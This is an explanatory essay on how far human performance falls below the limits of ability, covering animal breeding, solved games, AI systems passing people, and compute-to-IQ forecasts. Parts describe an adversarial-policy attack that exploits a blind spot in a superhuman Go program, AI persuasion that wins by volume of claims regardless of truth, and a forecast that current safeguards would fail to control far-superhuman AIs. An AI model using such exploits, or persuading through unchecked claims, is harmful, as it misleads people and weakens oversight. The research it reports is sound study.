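Nobody knows whether intelligence would respond to selection more like the oil content of corn kernels or the speed of horses. A plant can raise its oil content by making more of one substance, but better thinking may require many parts of the brain to change together.

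### Breeding for brains and learning

The guppy experiments selected directly for brain size. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports that relative brain size differed by 13.6 per cent between the large-brained and small-brained lines after four generations. The large-brained females learned better in a test that required telling different numbers of symbols apart, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer young. Later experiments found that they also had shorter lives and weaker innate immunity. Together, these results are direct evidence for the kind of trade-off that evolutionary theory predicts.

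The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the results showed that larger brains improve learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). Later tests gave mixed results. *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. But in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, females had to learn which of two colours to choose, and the researchers then switched the correct colour ten times. The large-brained females were no better at adopting an efficient strategy.

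Leslie Aiello helped propose that smaller guts made larger brains possible in human ancestors. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, she said she was concerned about extending the result beyond guppies and wanted to see similar experiments in mammals such as mice. Even if people faced the same trade-off, a smaller gut would matter less to someone with plenty of cooked food. The experiment also provides little evidence of how far selection could increase brain size, because the difference between the lines was modest and part of it came from shrinkage in the small-brained lines.

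In an experiment published in 2002, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected fruit flies for their ability to learn. They gave the flies orange and pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. They then offered both flavours without quinine and bred only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They alternated the bitter flavour between generations so that an inborn preference for one fruit would not help. Within about 15 generations, the selected flies learned faster and remembered for longer.

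The original flies must already have carried variants for better learning, but natural selection had not made those variants common. A second experiment, in 2003, suggested a reason by showing that larvae from the selected lines competed less well than larvae from unselected lines when food was scarce. In flies, at least, learning ability in the wild was well below what their genes allowed. This supports the idea that natural selection can leave an ability below its biological limit because improving it has drawbacks elsewhere in the body. The same may be true of people, but testing it with 15 generations of selection would take about 400 years.

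Animals bred to learn one task better may not be more intelligent overall. Robert Tryon bred one line of "bright" rats that made few errors in a maze and one line of "dull" rats that made many. After seven generations, their error scores hardly overlapped. In 1949 Lloyd Searle tested their descendants on other tasks. The bright rats did better on some and worse on others, and the two lines seemed to differ as much in hunger and fearfulness as in learning. Human mental abilities tend to be correlated, so selecting people for test scores would probably affect a wider range of abilities. But it could still favour traits such as patience or calmness under pressure, which raise scores without improving reasoning.

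## Task performance: people and AI systems against the best possible score

Some tasks have a known best possible result, so researchers can measure how far people fall short of it. On other tasks, nobody knows the best possible result, but a machine has beaten every person, which shows that people had not reached it. This evidence is more direct than evidence from genes or skulls, but it applies only to the task tested.

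### Senses near their limits

Rod cells can respond to a single photon. In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (2016), Jonathan Tinsley, Alipasha Vaziri and colleagues tested whether people can notice one. Volunteers sat in the dark while a device sent one photon towards the eye at one of two moments, and they had to say which. They were right in 51.6 per cent of about 2,400 trials, when guessing would give 50. In the trials where they felt most confident, they were right 60 per cent of the time, which is unlikely to be luck.

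People can therefore just detect a single photon, but very unreliably. Most photons that reach the eye never set off a signal. If one in ten does, even a perfect brain would be right in only 55 per cent of trials, because it would have to guess whenever no signal arrived. The best laboratory detectors catch more than 90 per cent of photons, so an eye could be much better than ours.

People also combine their senses well. In *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (2002), Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had people judge the height of a ridge by sight, by touch and by both. The best way to combine two noisy estimates is to weight each by one divided by its variance (the square of its SD). If sight has an SD of 3 millimetres and touch an SD of 4, sight should get 64 per cent of the weight, and the combined estimate has an SD of 2.4. When Ernst and Banks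 made the picture noisier, people relied more on touch, by about as much as this rule predicts.

In the example, someone who gave both senses equal weight would have an SD of 2.5 millimetres, only 4 per cent worse than the best. In many tasks, a worse method scores almost as well as the best one, so near-perfect accuracy doesn't prove that the brain has a near-perfect method. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, reviewed many studies in which people fell short of the best possible decisions. For example, people set poor thresholds for saying that they had seen something and misjudged how confident to be. Rahnev and Denison also warn that researchers can make almost any behaviour look optimal by changing their assumptions about what a person knows and wants.

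### Mental arithmetic and the pace of thought

People are much further from the limit at newer tasks. In 1980 the Indian performer Shakuntala Devi multiplied two 13-digit numbers in her head in 28 seconds, according to Guinness World Records. The method taught in schools needs 169 single-digit multiplications, which would be about six a second. An ordinary computer chip does billions of multiplications a second. Most people could not do the calculation in their heads at all, since they can hold only five to nine digits in mind.

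In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated that deliberate thought handles only about 10 bits of information a second, although the senses take in around a billion. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Someone who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded has to memorise one of 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, which is 65 bits. The best solvers memorise it in about five and a half seconds, a rate of about 12 bits a second.

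The 100-gigabit link mentioned earlier carries ten billion times as much. But a low rate doesn't mean each decision is poor. A chess player choosing among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, whether the move is a blunder or the best on the board. The rate also leaves out unconscious work, such as recognising a face, which takes far more processing than its short answer suggests.

### Solved games

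Mathematicians call a game solved when they know the result of perfect play. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta showed that checkers (English draughts) is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 500 billion billion positions, and the team had been running computers on the problem, with interruptions, since 1989.

At least one person had come close to this ceiling. Marion Tinsley, an American mathematics professor, lost fewer than ten serious games in about 45 years. A perfect player could have beaten him only when he made a mistake, which he rarely did. He therefore had very little room to improve at avoiding defeat, though a machine might still have been better at setting traps for weaker opponents.

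Chess is too large to solve from the starting position, but computers have worked out every position with seven or fewer pieces. They begin with all the checkmates and work backwards, recording which positions lead to them and in how many moves. These tables show that grandmasters can be far from perfect even in simple positions. In the 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson used such a table to defend a king and rook against a king and queen. Walter Browne, who had won the United States championship several times, bet that he could win with the queen within 50 moves. The table showed that he could win in 31, but he failed to do it in 50. After a couple of weeks of study he tried again and won on the fiftieth move.

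Browne had spent his life on chess and the ending had only four pieces, but few practical games reach it, and the best defensive moves looked strange to him. People can apparently get very close to perfect play in a game, as Tinsley did, or remain far from it, and it is hard to tell which without knowing the best moves.

### Is there a greatest possible intelligence?

The same idea can apply to intelligence as a whole. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses a formal measure that Hutter developed with Shane Legg. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent gets a score between 0 and 1 in every environment that a computer could simulate, and its intelligence is the weighted sum of these scores. An environment whose shortest description is *K* bits long has a weight of 2^−*K*, so simpler environments count for more.

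If each score has a maximum, their weighted sum has one too. Hutter calls the agent that reaches this maximum AIXI. No machine can compute AIXI's choices, but a machine could get closer and closer to them. Hutter compares this with chess, where a perfect strategy exists but would probably need more computation than the universe could provide.

Knowing that this scale has a maximum isn't enough to work out how much better than people a mind could be. Hutter doubts that humans are already close to the maximum, but "cannot rule it out either". He also suggests that a tiny lead on the scale might decide who survives, much as a fraction of a second decides a race. If so, a mind that scored only slightly higher than people could still have an enormous advantage over them.

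Nobody can settle the matter by calculating a human score, because the shortest descriptions are impossible to compute in general and depend on the language used to write them. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a sufficiently odd choice of language can drastically change the ranking of agents, and they concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". Intelligence defined this way has an upper limit, but we can't use the definition to work out how far below it people are.

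### How long machines took to pass the best players

Games without a known solution can still show whether people are at the limit, because a machine may beat them. Grace's group, AI Impacts, has estimated how long programs took to improve from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best person. The chess figures come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the Go figures from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and the rest from AI Impacts' summaries of similar work:

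| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to above the best person | About 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | Beginner to above the best person | More than 30 years (to 2017) |
| English draughts | Beginner to above the best person | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a computer strategy game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Naming the object in a photograph | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

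AI Impacts ends the chess period in 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902. The highest human rating was 2851 at the time and has since risen to 2882. AI Impacts doesn't use Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov as the end point because winning one match doesn't prove that a program is stronger overall.

Chess programs kept improving at least as fast after they passed people. Based on figures from AI Impacts, they gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until 2020, when the best program reached 3558. That was 676 points above the human record, which means odds of about 49 to 1 by the usual rating formula. By 2025, computer rating lists put the free program Stockfish at around 3650. These lists are based mostly on games between programs, so the gap between programs and people is approximate, but no grandmaster now has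 a serious chance in a match.

When an AI system beats the best person at a task, it proves that the best possible score is above that person's by at least the winning margin. The win doesn't show how much higher the best possible score is, or whether the best people fall short of it on other tasks.

The best chess programs may be close to perfect play by this measure. Most experts think that perfect play leads to a draw, and the strongest programs already draw most games that start from the normal position. If a perfect player beat today's best program in one game out of ten and drew the rest, it would score 55 per cent, a lead of only 35 rating points. People could then be hundreds of points below the ceiling while the best program was almost at it.

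A machine's victory may also show that people were performing below their own biological limit. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a strong Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. Move quality hardly changed for decades, then improved soon after the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. The professionals' brains were the same as before, so the long plateau occurred because they had stopped finding better ideas on their own, not because they had reached the limit of what human brains could do.

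A Go program that beats every human champion can still play far below the best possible level in some positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go program. This revealed that KataGo failed to detect the danger when an opponent slowly surrounded a ring-shaped group of its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned this method and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a similar program.

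### Mathematics in 2026

Until recently, the clearest examples of machines outperforming people came from games, but they now include mathematics. Mathematicians had tried since 1859 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude.

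The proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Someone writing 100 lines a day would have needed more than 460 years to write that many. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that versions in ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages. The people who maintain Lean and its library confirmed the next day that the code proves the hypothesis.

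Alpöge and Claude shared the work on the proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he planned to combine two ideas that had worked on a simpler problem, and that he guided Claude to the right version of the full problem. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and made dozens of suggestions that astonished him. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done it alone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the proof seems to have needed its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. OpenAI had released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

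Two other results from 2026 involved less human thought. Claude is the listed author of a paper on the Riemann zeta function (Claude 2026), which credits the model with the argument and its verification. A person posed the problem and guided the investigation. In November the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the least total weight. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

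The share of the work done by AI matters less for headroom than for whether machines have passed people by themselves. If a mathematician with Claude can prove in months what nobody had proved in 167 years, unaided people were not at the limit of what is possible in mathematics. But a proof is either correct or not, so it has no score that could show how much room is left above it.

The spanning-tree result shows a task ceiling unusually clearly. Any method has to read the cost of every link, so its running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of links. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan published a method that meets this limit on average, but it relies on random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle published one that doesn't, but it misses the limit by a factor that grows extremely slowly and would stay below five for any network that could physically exist.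 The new method removes that factor without using random choices. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades, so there was real room to get better at discovering algorithms, though almost none to make the algorithm itself faster. No future mind could improve on the new method's speed by more than a constant factor.

### Reliability on easy questions

Models that help to prove famous theorems still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions, in 136 groups of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues estimated that the same models would give 16 correct answers in a row, four for each variant,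 in an average of 86 per cent of the groups. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest estimate, at 92 per cent.

The best possible score is 100 per cent, so the models have room to improve, but the test doesn't show that people are more reliable. Four people each answered one question from every group once, without a calculator or other help, and got 90.8 per cent right. A person with a 90.8 per cent chance of being right on each of 16 independent tries would get all 16 right only about 21 per cent of the time. People's mistakes probably cluster on particular questions, as the models' do, so the true figure would be higher, but nobody measured it.

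The choice of questions also favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had answered incorrectly and at least three of the four people had answered correctly. The human score was 80.3 per cent before they removed the questions that people found hard.

People did best on questions about pictures and worst on mathematics and language. For example, three of the four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened. The models did best on mathematics and worst on pictures. Giving the Gemini 4 Carbon model more time to reason raised its reliability on mathematical questions from 55 to 98 per cent, but on pictures only from 67 to 70.

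A machine can be far better than the best person at proving theorems and worse than an ordinary child at counting keys on a ring. Room to improve on human performance in mathematics is no evidence of such room in vision, where evolution has had much longer to work.

### Is persuasion close to its ceiling?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that chess is a misleading example because machines can far outperform people at only a few real-world tasks. At many others, in their view, much of the error is unavoidable because the world is partly random, and trained people are already close to the best possible result. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at two such tasks, forecasting events such as elections and persuading people to act against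 their own interests.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, provide the best test so far of the claim about persuasion. In three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages for about a quarter of an hour with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The debaters included four world champions and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the change in agreement compared with a chat about something else:

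| Persuader | Change, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI scored well above the best human persuaders, whose results levelled off at about ten points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above 9.9. The best debaters in the world did only a little better than talented amateurs, and coaching added too little to rule out chance. Testing only people might therefore have suggested that ten points was the limit of the task itself. Similar plateaus in other fields may be misleading in the same way.

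The AI's advantage came mainly from speed. It replied almost at once with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the number of claims mattered more than whether they were true.

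So the AI wasn't better at choosing what to say in 50 words, and people may be close to the limit there. But how far people are from the limit depends on the constraints, and in the real world a machine doesn't have to type slowly. A debater could also match the AI by using one to write messages, although the AI would then be doing most of the persuading.

Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction is harder to test, because agreeing with a policy is not against anyone's interests. A fourth experiment came closer by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Donating costs people money, but many are glad to have given, so it is still very different from being talked into handing over their savings.

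The effects also faded. Among people questioned again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. There may therefore be a low limit to how much a single conversation can change someone's mind for good. Persuaders who can return many times might achieve more, and a machine could do so cheaply. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text messages between strangers, so a trusted friend or a good speaker in the same room might still be more persuasive than the AI or the people in the study.

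### Forecasting

Forecasters can lose points even when they do everything right. The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. If an event's real probability is *p* and a forecaster says *f*, the average score is:

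*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first part is irreducible noise, which remains even for a perfect forecaster. For an event with a true probability of 30 per cent, this noise is 0.21. Someone who forecasts 40 per cent scores 0.22 on average, so an error of ten percentage points worsens the score by only 0.01. Good forecasters can therefore have very similar scores even if one is much better informed.

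In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. On a scale adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In summer 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, ahead of most human entrants. On these results, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction had held for forecasting until then, although models have improved a lot since.

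Even a tie would not show that people are near the best possible score, because nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' 0.081 is noise. If noise accounts for 0.07, their probabilities are typically wrong by about 10 percentage points. If it accounts for only 0.02, they are typically wrong by about 25 points, and a better forecaster could score much better.

The amount of noise also depends on what a forecaster can find out. According to Mowshowitz, just before Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Metaculus users expected one in about 2035. Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent. The proof was complete four days before the announcement, so the event was almost certain by then, but the evidence was not public. A more intelligent forecaster with the same information might have done little better, while an ordinary person who had seen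 Alpöge's files would have got it right.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that how soon AI has its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. This argument doesn't require people to be near the limit of ability, because slow adoption would delay the effects however far AI could surpass them.

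They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks whose answers are easy to check and its results on open-ended tasks. Chess and Lean proofs have clear scores, which make it easier both to train a machine and to prove that it has outperformed people. Nobody has a comparable score for running a company or choosing a good research topic, so there is less evidence for or against headroom on such tasks.

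### Noise and chaos

Chaotic systems are hard to predict even though they contain no randomness, because small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If errors in a weather forecast double every day and a half, measurements ten times as accurate make the forecast useful for only five more days (1.5 × log₂ 10). Each further five days would need another tenfold improvement. In the real atmosphere, even that would not be enough, because errors in small features, such as single clouds and gusts, grow much faster than errors in large ones.

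In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that forecasts of day-to-day weather were useful up to about ten days ahead and could never be useful much beyond fifteen. If they are right, even a superintelligence with excellent instruments could add only about five days.

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that such limits are real but argues that they need not be anywhere near the human level. In weather forecasting, for example, a person who looks at the sky can say little about next week, while computer models were already about two thirds of the way to Zhang's limit in 2019. That limit is lower than we might wish, but far above what an unaided person can do.

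The best human forecasters also didn't need vast amounts of extra computation to outperform others. Sotala reports that superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than other forecasters about events 100 days away, although some of them spent only a few hours a day forecasting. They could not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, but questions about what would follow, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden, were much easier. Their accuracy shows that most people are well below the limit on such questions, but it doesn't show that superforecasters themselves could do much better.

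Some tasks also don't require long-range prediction. A sailor who can't predict the wind an hour ahead will usually still reach the harbour by adjusting the sails each time it changes. A machine could therefore gain an advantage over people in a chaotic situation by observing and reacting faster, even if it could predict no further ahead.

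## Forecasts that extend the human range upward

Several forecasters use the differences between people as a scale for how capable machines might become at research or management. A win at chess or a checked proof doesn't provide such a scale, because it shows only that a machine has passed people at one task. The forecasters estimate how many standard deviations of human ability, or IQ points, a machine gains from a given improvement in its training, then extrapolate past the most able person. Their estimates for the same improvement differ by more than a factor of five.

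### Effective compute

Developers make AI models better by training them with more computation and by finding better methods. Effective compute combines the two into one measure, the amount of computation that an older method would have needed to train an equally good model. If a company uses four times as much computation as it did a year ago, and its new methods get 2.5 times as much out of each operation, its effective compute has grown tenfold, or by one order of magnitude (OOM).

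Forecasters like this unit because each tenfold increase has tended to improve models by a similar amount. Recent growth has been about tenfold a year. But an older method may be unable to produce some abilities at any scale, in which case the comparison can't be made.

### Exam scores as a ruler

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, published by Redwood Research in June 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered what a millionfold increase in effective compute (six orders of magnitude) would bring. He chose this figure because it is roughly the increase he expects in the first year after AI takes over all the research at an AI company.

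Better software can make a model cheaper to run, faster or more able. Greenblatt guesses that each order of magnitude of software progress would bring three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) on the bell curve of people in a profession. Six orders of magnitude would then mean nearly 1,000 times as many copies, about four times the speed and a gain of 7.2 SDs. In a profession of two million people, the best person should be about five SDs above the median. An AI that started slightly below that person would finish about six SDs above them, a wider gap than the one between that person and the median.

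The figure of 1.2 SDs per OOM comes mainly from exams that people also take. Greenblatt converted the percentile scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, into SDs. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE (a test for postgraduate applicants), 1.2 on the LSAT (for law schools) and 1.9 in calculus. The average lead was 1.2 SDs, and GPT-4 had perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, so the rate is between 0.8 and 1.2 SDs per OOM. Three later models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, each scored about one SD above the one before in programming and mathematics contests. Greenblatt chose a rate near the top of the 0.8 to 1.2 range because evidence from Go programs and from human brain size suggests faster gains.

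A standard deviation (SD) on these exams is probably smaller than an SD in the whole population. Law school applicants are more alike in verbal reasoning than people in general, so a model needs less improvement to move up one SD among applicants. Greenblatt acknowledges that he mixes SDs from different groups, but thinks other errors matter more.

He also tried measuring progress by rank, with each OOM improving an AI's rank by a factor of 20, as if it had gone from the 2,000th best person in a profession to the 100th best. The two methods treat the extremes very differently. By rank, each OOM makes the AI's human equal 20 times rarer. On a bell curve the factor keeps growing: people at three SDs are 17 times rarer than people at two, and people at six are almost 300 times rarer than people at five. The table starts with an AI that equals the 100th best of two million people and shows how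 rare its human equal would be:

| Increase in effective compute | By rank (20 times per OOM) | By SDs (1.2 per OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| None | One in 20,000 | One in 20,000 |
| 100 times | One in 8 million | One in 6 billion |
| 10,000 times | One in 3 billion | One in 10^18 |
| A million times | One in 10^12 | One in 10^28 |

In the last row, the AI is about two SDs above the best person when measured by rank, but six when measured by SDs. Greenblatt thinks rank fits better near the top of the human range, because AI has historically been slow to cross that range. Further up, he prefers SDs. He argues that the best Go program anyone could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, though perhaps only three to eight OOMs separate that program from the first one to beat the best human player.

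Greenblatt doesn't think people 11 SDs above the median could exist. He expects human variation to end at about seven to nine SDs, so beyond that point the bell curve represents whatever underlying quality makes people differ. He also thinks it plausible that returns fall sharply just above the human range.

The rate matters for safety. Greenblatt thinks current kinds of safeguards would probably fail to control AIs six SDs above the human range, at the speed and number he describes. People might just manage to control them if they were only four SDs above it and their speed and numbers were strictly limited.

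### How much room is left above human learning

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what would happen after AI took over AI research if the amount of hardware stayed fixed. They used human learning as a reference point to estimate the limit of software improvement. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second for 30 years, it uses about 10^24 operations. They estimate that the best possible software could learn as much from 10^24 operations as the brain's methods would from 10^28 to 10^34, an improvement of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.

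They reached this range by multiplying guesses about separate improvements, including these:

| Source of improvement | Reason for expecting it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better training data | People learn from material that nobody has organised as well as possible | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | Signals are slow, synapses learn only from nearby activity, and distant parts of the brain can't share the same connection strengths | 3 to 100 times |
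| Differences between people | Combining the best gene variants might add more than 100 IQ points | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | Evolution searches blindly, and the genome can hold only about a billion bits of instructions | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination | Copies could exchange their internal states instead of using language | 3 to 10 times |

These five gains multiply to between about 240-fold and 90-million-fold. Other gains, such as studying for 24 hours a day instead of eight, bring the total to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought the top of that range was extremely high and that they might have counted some gains twice, so they lowered the top to 10 orders of magnitude.

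The table may count some gains twice. If some people are more able because their brains have better learning rules, then "differences between people" and "a better learning algorithm" partly describe the same improvement. Multiplying all the lowest guesses together, and then all the highest, also exaggerates the range, giving 2.4 to 8 OOMs. If the five gains are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a log scale, their product has a 90 per cent chance of falling between about 4 and 6.5 OOMs.

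The figure for differences between people rests on a rule of thumb that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning adds about 30 IQ points. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, or about 100 points. Hsu estimates that existing gene variants could add 100 standard deviations. By the same rule, that would equal a gain of 15 orders of magnitude in computation, more than Davidson and Houlden allow for all improvements combined.

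The limit affects their forecast long before software reaches it. In their model, *r* is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Their median *r* starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero at the limit, so it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance. They expect the first AI that can do all AI research to learn less efficiently than people, which puts the limit 6 to 16 OOMs away. If the distance is 11 OOMs, progress speeds up for slightly less than two OOMs and then slows.

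Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that AI makes at least three years of progress within a single year, and about 20 per cent that it makes at least ten. They write that "we don't put much faith in the specific numbers" and say the distance to the limit is especially uncertain. The largest gain in training efficiency they found for any language model was about two orders of magnitude over three years, so even the low end of their range far exceeds any recorded gain.

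### Fifty IQ points for a factor of ten

A 2026 calculation converts effective compute into IQ points by comparing two sets of curves. In item response theory, a person's chance of answering a question correctly follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises. On a typical IQ question, that chance goes from 10 to 90 per cent over about 50 IQ points. Models' scores on a typical AI benchmark go from 10 to 90 per cent with about a tenfold increase (one OOM) in effective compute. If both curves measure the same kind of improvement, one OOM corresponds to about 50 IQ points.

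On this view, intelligence grows with the logarithm of computation, so exponential growth in computing brings only linear growth in intelligence. Doubling computing power every two years would add about 7 IQ points a year. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 orders of magnitude more effective compute and about nine orders of magnitude more training data, but people have written nothing at that level for a machine to learn from.

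At 50 points per OOM, an IQ of 3,000 would take 58 OOMs. Conventional chips can become only about five or six OOMs more efficient before they reach the minimum heat for erasing information. A machine that used the Sun's entire output might have about 25 OOMs more computing power than all of today's AI chips, which would add 1,250 points. An IQ of 3,000 may therefore be out of reach for anything built in the solar system. But at 100 points per OOM, it would take 29 OOMs, which the Sun's energy and four OOMs of better algorithms would provide.

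The estimate of IQ points per OOM is imprecise. The chance of a correct answer rises from 10 to 90 per cent over 25 IQ points for some IQ questions and over 70 or more for others. Benchmark scores take between half an OOM and two OOMs to make the same rise, so dividing the extremes gives anything from 12.5 to 140 points per OOM. How many OOMs a benchmark takes also depends on its designers, who often mix easy and hard questions so that models take longer to master it, and rarely publish a benchmark that models can already pass.

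A more direct check comes from TrackingAI, a project that gives models an IQ test with unpublished questions. The best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. Effective compute grew about tenfold a year, so this is close to Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 SDs (18 points) per tenfold increase, and less than half the higher estimate of 50 points. Defenders of the higher estimate usually argue that models have uneven abilities, so a few weak areas hold down their overall score. That may well be true, but it also means that a single IQ score describes models badly.

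Even a modest advantage in points could be decisive. If 50 points raise the chance of success from 10 to 90 per cent, they multiply the odds by 81, and 100 points multiply them by 6,561. On a problem that one mind solves 1 per cent of the time, a mind 100 points higher would succeed more than 98 per cent of the time. A limit far below an IQ of 3,000 could therefore still let machines win almost any intellectual contest with people.

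### Superintelligence defined by human gaps

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *AI Futures Model*, which defines levels of AI ability relative to the human range. An AI counts as superintelligent if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best people is twice the best people's lead over the median professional. The forecasters measure these gaps in standard deviations. To place an AI that does research on this scale, they imagine drawing unlimited human researchers from parallel Earths, find what share of them the AI would beat, and convert that share into standard deviations on a bell curve.

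If the best researcher in a company is three SDs above the median, a superintelligent AI researcher would be nine SDs above it. On a bell curve, about one person in 9 × 10^18 is that able, so finding one would mean searching a billion Earths where everybody was a researcher. If the best person in a profession is five SDs above the median, a superintelligent AI in that profession would be 15 SDs above it. About one person in 3 × 10^50 is that able, and 3 × 10^50 is about twice the number of atoms in the Earth.

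The definition fails if human brains have a limit. If no possible human could be more than eight SDs above the median, an AI slightly better than that would beat 100 per cent of researchers across all the parallel Earths, which converts to infinitely many SDs. Like Greenblatt, the forecasters have to assume that the bell curve continues beyond the point any human could reach.

The model then turns SDs into research results through "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 SDs above the median, gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. The model extends this exponentially, so each further SD multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5. An AI nine SDs above the median would get about 45 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher.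 In the full model, a limit on research taste eventually slows this growth.

The exponential shape has some support within the human range. In a survey with 12 responses, each SD near the top seemed to multiply the value of research by about as much as an SD lower down. But 12 opinions about living researchers are weak evidence for a curve that extends to nine SDs.

In the AI Futures Project's model, the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence depends heavily on how much research taste an AI gains each time effective compute doubles. If taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without extra hardware. This happens in 38 per cent of the simulations. In the median case, each doubling would take 20 per cent longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving.

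### One improvement, three answers

All these forecasts need an exchange rate between computation and human ability. The table applies three rates to the same millionfold increase in effective compute. The last column shows how much more valuable an AI's choice of experiments would become if research taste kept growing by a factor of 3.7 for every 3.1 SDs:

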